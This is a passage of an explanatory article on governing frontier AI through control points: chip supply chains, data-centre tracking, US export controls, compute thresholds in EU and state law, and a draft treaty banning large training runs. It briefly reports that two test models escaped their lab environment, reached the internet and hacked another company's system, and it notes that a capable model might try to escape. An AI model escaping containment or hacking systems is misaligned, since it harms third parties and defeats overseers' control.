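# Restricting advanced AI development: chips, training runs, models and uses as points of control

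## How an advanced AI system is built and what makes a stage easy to govern

Restrictions on advanced AI development are rules that slow, cap, license or forbid the building of the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. A rule can apply to the chips, the amount of computation in a training run, the training method, the finished model, what people do with the model, or the company behind it. Each of these is a control point, meaning a stage or input of AI development to which a restriction can attach. Some control points are easy to inspect but only loosely connected to danger, while others are closely connected to it but very hard to inspect.

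The choice became pressing in 2026, when people who build frontier models began to ask for limits on them. In late July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, to give society the option of slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September and for legislation on 30 November. Even then, Amodei (2026) described a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI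 may surpass people. President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford but start-ups cannot, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology executives also resent the suggestion that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own.

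### From the chip factory to the user

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies three technical inputs to an AI system: data, which the model learns from; algorithms, the procedures for learning, including the model's design and training method; and compute, the computing power that runs those procedures. Progress can come from any of the three. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had roughly the same data and compute as their predecessors but got much more out of both. Restricting one input therefore seldom stops AI systems from becoming more capable, because the other two keep improving. The chips that provide compute are physical objects, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a piece of code can copy it at almost no cost.

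The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to set a model's parameters. It accumulates during training, like the distance on a car's odometer. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days.

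The sequence begins in the chip industry. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, a very small number of factories (chiefly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC) make the advanced ones, and these factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. This stage generates purchase orders, shipping papers and export licences, and an inspector can count the chips themselves.

Buyers install the chips in data centres and wire thousands of them together into a cluster. A few developers own their clusters. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that most large developers belonged to or had partnerships with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the three companies that dominate cloud computing outside China. A large data centre needs land, building permits, a grid connection and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. The operator's billing records also show how many chips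 each customer had and for how long.

Pre-training, the first and usually the largest training stage, comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Training software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer's engineers run the process, often with a cloud company's staff maintaining the cluster, and their logs record the chips, the hours and the falling error. Outsiders can see much less. Heavy power use shows that a cluster is busy, but not what it is computing. When Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, the public learned of it from its CEO, Amodei, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put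 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported.

Post-training is any training of a model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training involves more parties than pre-training, since outside contractors write tasks and grade answers, and other AI models do some of the grading. It is also harder to trace, because it can consist of many separate runs with no obvious last one, and the evidence lies in supplier contracts and the developer's own logs. A regulator can no longer assume that post-training a frontier model takes much less compute than pre-training. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this was typically the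 case, but developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Security staff and system administrators control the files, and access logs and network records are the main evidence of where the files have gone. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

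Inference is running a trained model to produce output without changing its parameters. The developer's own staff are usually the first to do this with a new model, often well before the public hears of it. This internal deployment now includes using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI figures that put the work of its AI agents at about three days for every day its human researchers work. Customers don't see this activity. The evidence is in company records, and Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the law mostly doesn't require companies to share them. One bill they describe, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal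 use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models being tested had escaped their laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

Public release is the most visible stage. The developer either offers the model as a service on computers it controls or publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then said to have open weights. Both routes come with announcements and documentation, and both let outsiders test the model. Once the model is released, its users can range from schoolchildren to armies, and inference for so many people takes a great deal of hardware. Inference already occupied most of the world's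 AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A company that hosts its own model can record what customers ask of it and cut a customer off, but a developer that has published its weights can't do this to people who run the model themselves.

In practice, a developer can restrict each of the late stages separately. In the autumn of 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of one model, pushed back the full internal deployment of another and paused the general release of new frontier models. A law that compelled any one of these decisions would have left the company free to make the other two as it chose.

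### Five tests for a control point

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of AI. Whether a tool would work depends on the control point it acts on, and control points can be compared by asking five questions.

1. Can an outsider observe it? A control point is legible if an outsider can observe, measure and check it without relying on the developer's word. A data centre's outer shell is legible from orbit. The instructions that an engineer gives to an AI agent inside the company are not. Amodei's answer, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out as the first of three steps, is to give independent evaluators the access of an employee. That brings much more into view, although an evaluator who works inside a company depends on its cooperation in a way that a satellite does not.

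2. Can it be measured before the dangerous system exists? An inspector can count chips years before anyone uses them for a particular model, and a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins. A test of what a model can do needs a model to test. Rodriguez, who likes the logic of safety checkpoints, concedes that by the time a model triggers one, hackers could steal it, or a capable enough model might try to escape.

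3. Does it track the risk? Rodriguez compares a cap on computing power to a limit on how much fuel a car may burn, which holds the car back only until engineers build a more efficient engine. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, also call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

4. Can a developer reach the same result another way? The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, has proposed making companies spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 per cent, on serving outside customers, so that less remains for building new models. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* its researchers also describe the way round their own rule. A company could have a customer use the model to generate training data and then take the data back. They would close the gap by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data from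 outside or to train on customer data, which gives the auditor two more things to verify.

5. What harmless activity does the rule also hit? Fist and colleagues, whose lead authors work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want any intervention to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Sacks's complaint belongs here too. He argues that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

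Improving a rule in one respect can weaken it in another. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022, it exempted consumer devices such as gaming chips. The exemption spared a large and mostly harmless trade, but it also made the controls easier to get around. Sastry and colleagues warned that as consumer chips grow more powerful, buyers could use them for the purposes the controls were meant to block.

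The sharpest conflict is between what an auditor can measure and what makes a system dangerous. The 70 per cent floor on customer service, for example, is easy to measure but weakly tied to risk. An auditor with access to a company's records can add up chips and hours. But the AI Futures Project itself expects a fixed share to provide most of its extra time while systems are still relatively weak. Its researchers care most about slowing down later, when an error would do more harm and the extra time would be more useful.

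Their preferred long-run rule has the opposite fault. It would cap the risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as a permanent AI takeover, below 1 per cent a month, but nobody can measure that probability directly. Outside assessors would have to estimate it, and companies would press them for a low number. The project's researchers also acknowledge that a malicious government could use such a subjective standard against a company it disliked.

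How easy a stage is to govern depends largely on where it falls in the building sequence. The early stages involve heavy, expensive objects that an outsider can find and count, but the same chips can run a weather forecast, a chatbot or a dangerous model. What the system can do, and what it tends to do unprompted, takes shape during training and exists as information inside a company. Later rules therefore tend to be better targeted than early ones but harder to check and enforce. Public release is the main exception because it comes late and is easy to see, but by then the developer may have been running the model internally for months.

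## Chips and data centres

Hardware is the easiest control point for an outsider to inspect, and most plans for an enforceable limit on AI start from it. Sastry and colleagues base the case for governing compute on four properties. Compute is detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is quantifiable, because each type of chip has a known speed and an inspector can add the speeds up. It is excludable, because a government can prevent someone from getting chips. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies handling nearly every advanced chip. All four properties hold best for new chips on their way to large data centres, and weaken once chips have passed to new owners or sit in small groups.

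### The companies that make AI chips

ASML's lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, using extreme ultraviolet light for the most advanced chips. Carl Zeiss, a German optics company, supplies the mirrors that focus this light. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to stacks of very fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. More companies design AI chips, including Nvidia, which leads, AMD, Google, Intel, Huawei and smaller firms such as Cerebras. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers.

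Because only a few companies carry out the critical steps in making AI chips, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this feasible today. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few key sites. Factories for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. The study covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

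Counting chips at the factory does not show who receives them. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. If so, chips were diverted even at the most concentrated step in the supply chain, because TSMC did not know its real customer.

### Finding and tracking chips

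Inspectors need a common unit because chips differ widely in speed. One such unit, the H100-equivalent, is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. Both units measure a chip's maximum capacity, so they don't show how much of that capacity is in use.

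The search for chips can begin with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes collecting several years of these records from chip companies, distributors and server makers and comparing them with what chip owners declare.

Public sources show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Much less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which it checks against permits, company documents and satellite images, covers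 facilities that house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch set out to list only large sites, so a government that can demand records should be able to locate a much larger share.

Satellites are good at finding large data centres. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, and a data centre with 10,000 of them needs about 10 megawatts once servers and cooling are included. At that size operators install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite detection starts to fail below 10 megawatts. They base this on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. But the test included only four smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more than open research suggests.

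Electricity records also help inspectors find data centres, which draw steady power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 in the United States alone. Inspectors can use unusual loads to choose which sites to visit, and can then confirm that a site is a data centre because the racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside.

Sales records go out of date when an owner moves or resells a chip. A register can track these changes by linking each chip's serial number to its owner and location. Under the draft treaty, each country would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

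Location verification could check such a register between inspections. GPS is unsuitable because attackers can fake its signals and data centre walls often block them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that cryptographically proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Several servers in different places narrow the area further. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, rates schemes that time replies in this way the most promising of the methods it compares.

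Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of chip location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not to reliably distinguish between two neighbouring data centres. A well-resourced state might also fake a chip's location.

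A chip's location also doesn't identify the person using it over the internet. A developer in one country can rent a cluster in another while every chip stays where the register lists it. To close this gap, cloud companies have to check who their customers are and who owns them, as banks do under "know your customer" rules.

### US export controls as a test

The United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China since 2022, so its export controls show how these methods perform against determined buyers. It loosened the rules at the start of 2026 and tightened them at the end of the year. In January, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for some chips. The change covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's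 H200, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), and a third party in the United States must test them before export. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to US customers, and require the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users.

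Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. China's access to the strongest American hardware therefore depends largely on smuggling and renting.

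Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites a figure of 140,000 advanced chips diverted in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought in 100,000 to 1 million H100s. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

Individual cases are firmer evidence that the trade exists. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The article also describes the enforcement agency's resources as extremely constrained. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 1 December 2026 he conceded under oath that some chips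 had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

Chinese developers could use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting access to overseas data centres, until the Commerce Department addressed the loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre needs permission if it later takes on such a customer. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,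 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the parties file monthly reports on the chips.

The rule makes suppliers responsible for identifying customers. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask about those customers, although the data centre still provides the answers. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

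The threshold of 12 million TPP leaves a fair amount of computing power available, equal to about 758 H100s. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, these chips could reach the draft treaty's limit for training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 15 days. The US rule is meant to slow China's largest developers, so it can leave out clusters that a worldwide ban would have to cover.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the act in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted non-electronic methods, including periodic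 on-site audits and certification by a US company that keeps secure control of the chips.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own location-checking software. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Governments elsewhere are also asking for more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

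Huang's main argument against the controls is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. If he is right, the controls could eventually weaken the concentration of supply they rely on, because a second supply chain would develop outside US control. Supporters of tighter rules want to restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The Match Act, part of the same defence package, would limit sales of this equipment to China, where ASML still expects to earn about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue.

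### The 16-chip rule

A worldwide ban on dangerous training has much less room for error than export controls, which can keep a rival behind even if some chips leak. One large hidden cluster could be enough to defeat the ban. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in a facility that its government has declared to an international technical body and opened to inspectors.

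Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists would fall below the threshold. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it, so the rule could apply to university departments and small companies. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Large data centres would stay where they are, under monitoring. Smaller clusters might have to move to a shared site, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

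The limit of 16 H100s is based on how long a forbidden training run would take. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval for a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans one. A lower limit would be safer, but small clusters are hard to find. The table lists the training times and timetable from Scher and colleagues alongside the physical signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

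| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Substation and very large cooling plant | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | Day 10 |
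| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | Year 2 |

One article of the draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in the appendix runs into the second year for the smallest ones. Until then, the draft relies on small clusters being slow.

Researchers also disagree about whether a rule should set its threshold as low as 16 chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and focusing on industrial-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips and monitoring, but they see a greater danger in the concentration of power that superintelligence might bring. The choice between these positions depends mainly on how much computation a dangerous system needs.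 If only huge clusters can produce one, the 16-chip rule requires a lot of inspection for little benefit.

### Chips already sold

Tracking new chips does not cover the millions that companies have already installed. Scher and colleagues argue that this problem will not fade as new production outgrows the old stock, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Training times support their argument, since a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could pass the draft's 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips into China in 2024, enough to fill 14 clusters of 10,000 chips.

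Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after further work to trace ownership, and they treat this number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest hidden cluster could be far smaller, since a chip with no publicly known owner may belong to an ordinary business. But they do not think inspectors can rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

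Adding location checks to old chips would only partly help. Owners could decline the software update, and a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. Until then, finding old chips depends on sales records and on the technicians who built a site, the suppliers who equipped it, and employees willing to report it. Small sites are harder to find this way because they employ fewer people.

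The search for hidden chips also becomes harder each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third annually. If that rate continues, a job that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000, but one with 1,100 would resemble a hospital's cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known sites.

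### Training spread over many sites

The training times above assume that the chips work as a single cluster. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods need less communication, which makes it easier to train across distant sites. If communication took no time, *n* equal clusters would finish in 1/*n* of the time one takes. Twenty clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks instead of two years. Real systems gain less than this, and the effectiveness of a small-cluster limit depends on how much less.

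The draft treaty partly addresses this through its definition of a cluster. Chips count together if they share a location, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to perform a task together. The limit covers speed and also memory, which is set at 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit restricts the size of model a small site can help train. The US rule on remote access similarly adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work.

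These definitions determine whether a network is legal, but inspectors still have to find it. A connection above 25 gigabits a second is unusual outside a data centre and may leave records with a telecommunications company. Traffic on a slower network of small sites could look like ordinary internet traffic. Its operators would still have to buy the hardware, which would cost about $10 million for twenty clusters at 2025 prices, and more sites usually mean more people who know about the project. Under the draft, governments would therefore make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but they would not have to register every chip.

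If the computation needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be enough, and this approach will reach its limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they would object to it morally even if it worked. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, so that inspectors do not have to watch a growing amount of hardware.

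## Limits on the computation used in a training run

A register of chips shows who could train a powerful model, but it doesn't limit what they train. A compute threshold applies to the training run itself, triggering a duty or prohibition when the run uses more than a set amount of compute. Existing laws use thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above its limit, so a badly chosen threshold would do far more damage in the treaty than in those laws.

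### Estimating the computation

A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins from two planned quantities, the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it will train on:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

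6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

The formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra amount that long texts require, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ given by a detailed count.

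Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their network for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters in use. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion of them for each token would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below the EU threshold despite having more than twice as many parameters as the 400-billion-parameter model.

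The other method, the hardware method, estimates computation from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. In language-model training, chips typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of their peak speed. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of about two. They recommend that developers report both figures, because a large gap between them would point to an error or a false declaration. They prefer the hardware method for regulation, because a cloud company can confirm the figures without learning how the model works.

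### Thresholds that trigger scrutiny

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, along with how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests found. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

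California then became the main source of American rules. Its governor vetoed one bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. These developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, does not forbid training runs of any size.

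Federal action could remove both states' thresholds without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them.

The EU has the lowest of these general thresholds and the strongest powers to enforce it. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattack.

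A developer whose model exceeds the computation threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Amendments that took effect a week earlier delayed other parts of the act but not the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026). Its requests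 for information did not mean that it had found any violation.

The EU threshold now covers far more models than it did at first. In July 2024, only one model available in Europe had officially crossed it, though a handful of others probably had too. Erben and colleagues later projected the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. They advised raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At that threshold, the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer qualify automatically.

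The act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. A higher threshold would fit the advice of Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement. She said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that regulators should focus on the few companies building the most capable models.

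The fullest defence of this kind of rule is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses some time and money but can still release it.

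Many experts accept this limited role for compute, but few would rely on it alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, with an average rating of 1.20. They agreed less strongly that it should be used to select systems for further scrutiny, with an average of 0.68. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed even that use, averaging −0.17, while the others averaged 0.79. The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute.

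### A threshold that prohibits

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty sets two main limits on training a new model:

| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
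| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Before a run in the middle band, the developer's government would have to give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block it. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

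The draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. People could also keep using existing models, but further training of them would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to ban the training run behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars, so the ban would also affect developers much smaller than the largest companies.

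MIRI does not claim that models of this size are dangerous today. It favours a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Its researchers compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. They also expect a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a 10²⁴ run will produce a more capable model.

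The lower limit of 10²² is meant to exempt hobbyists and ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues say models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

The two limits also fit the treaty's 16-chip rule. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors are unlikely to catch a 10²² run on a small hidden cluster, which is one practical reason to leave such runs unrestricted. MIRI thinks inspectors might detect a two-year run, which would be far longer than the two to four months developers usually take.

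Higher limits would be easier to enforce, because a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight. Its researchers accept that too low a limit would sacrifice a great deal of value, but they consider too high a limit very dangerous. They describe their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

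Earlier arms treaties, like this one, limited a measurable quantity in place of the danger itself. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of them. But kilotons and tonnage are more closely related to military power than FLOP are to the abilities of an AI system.

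### Why regulators count computation

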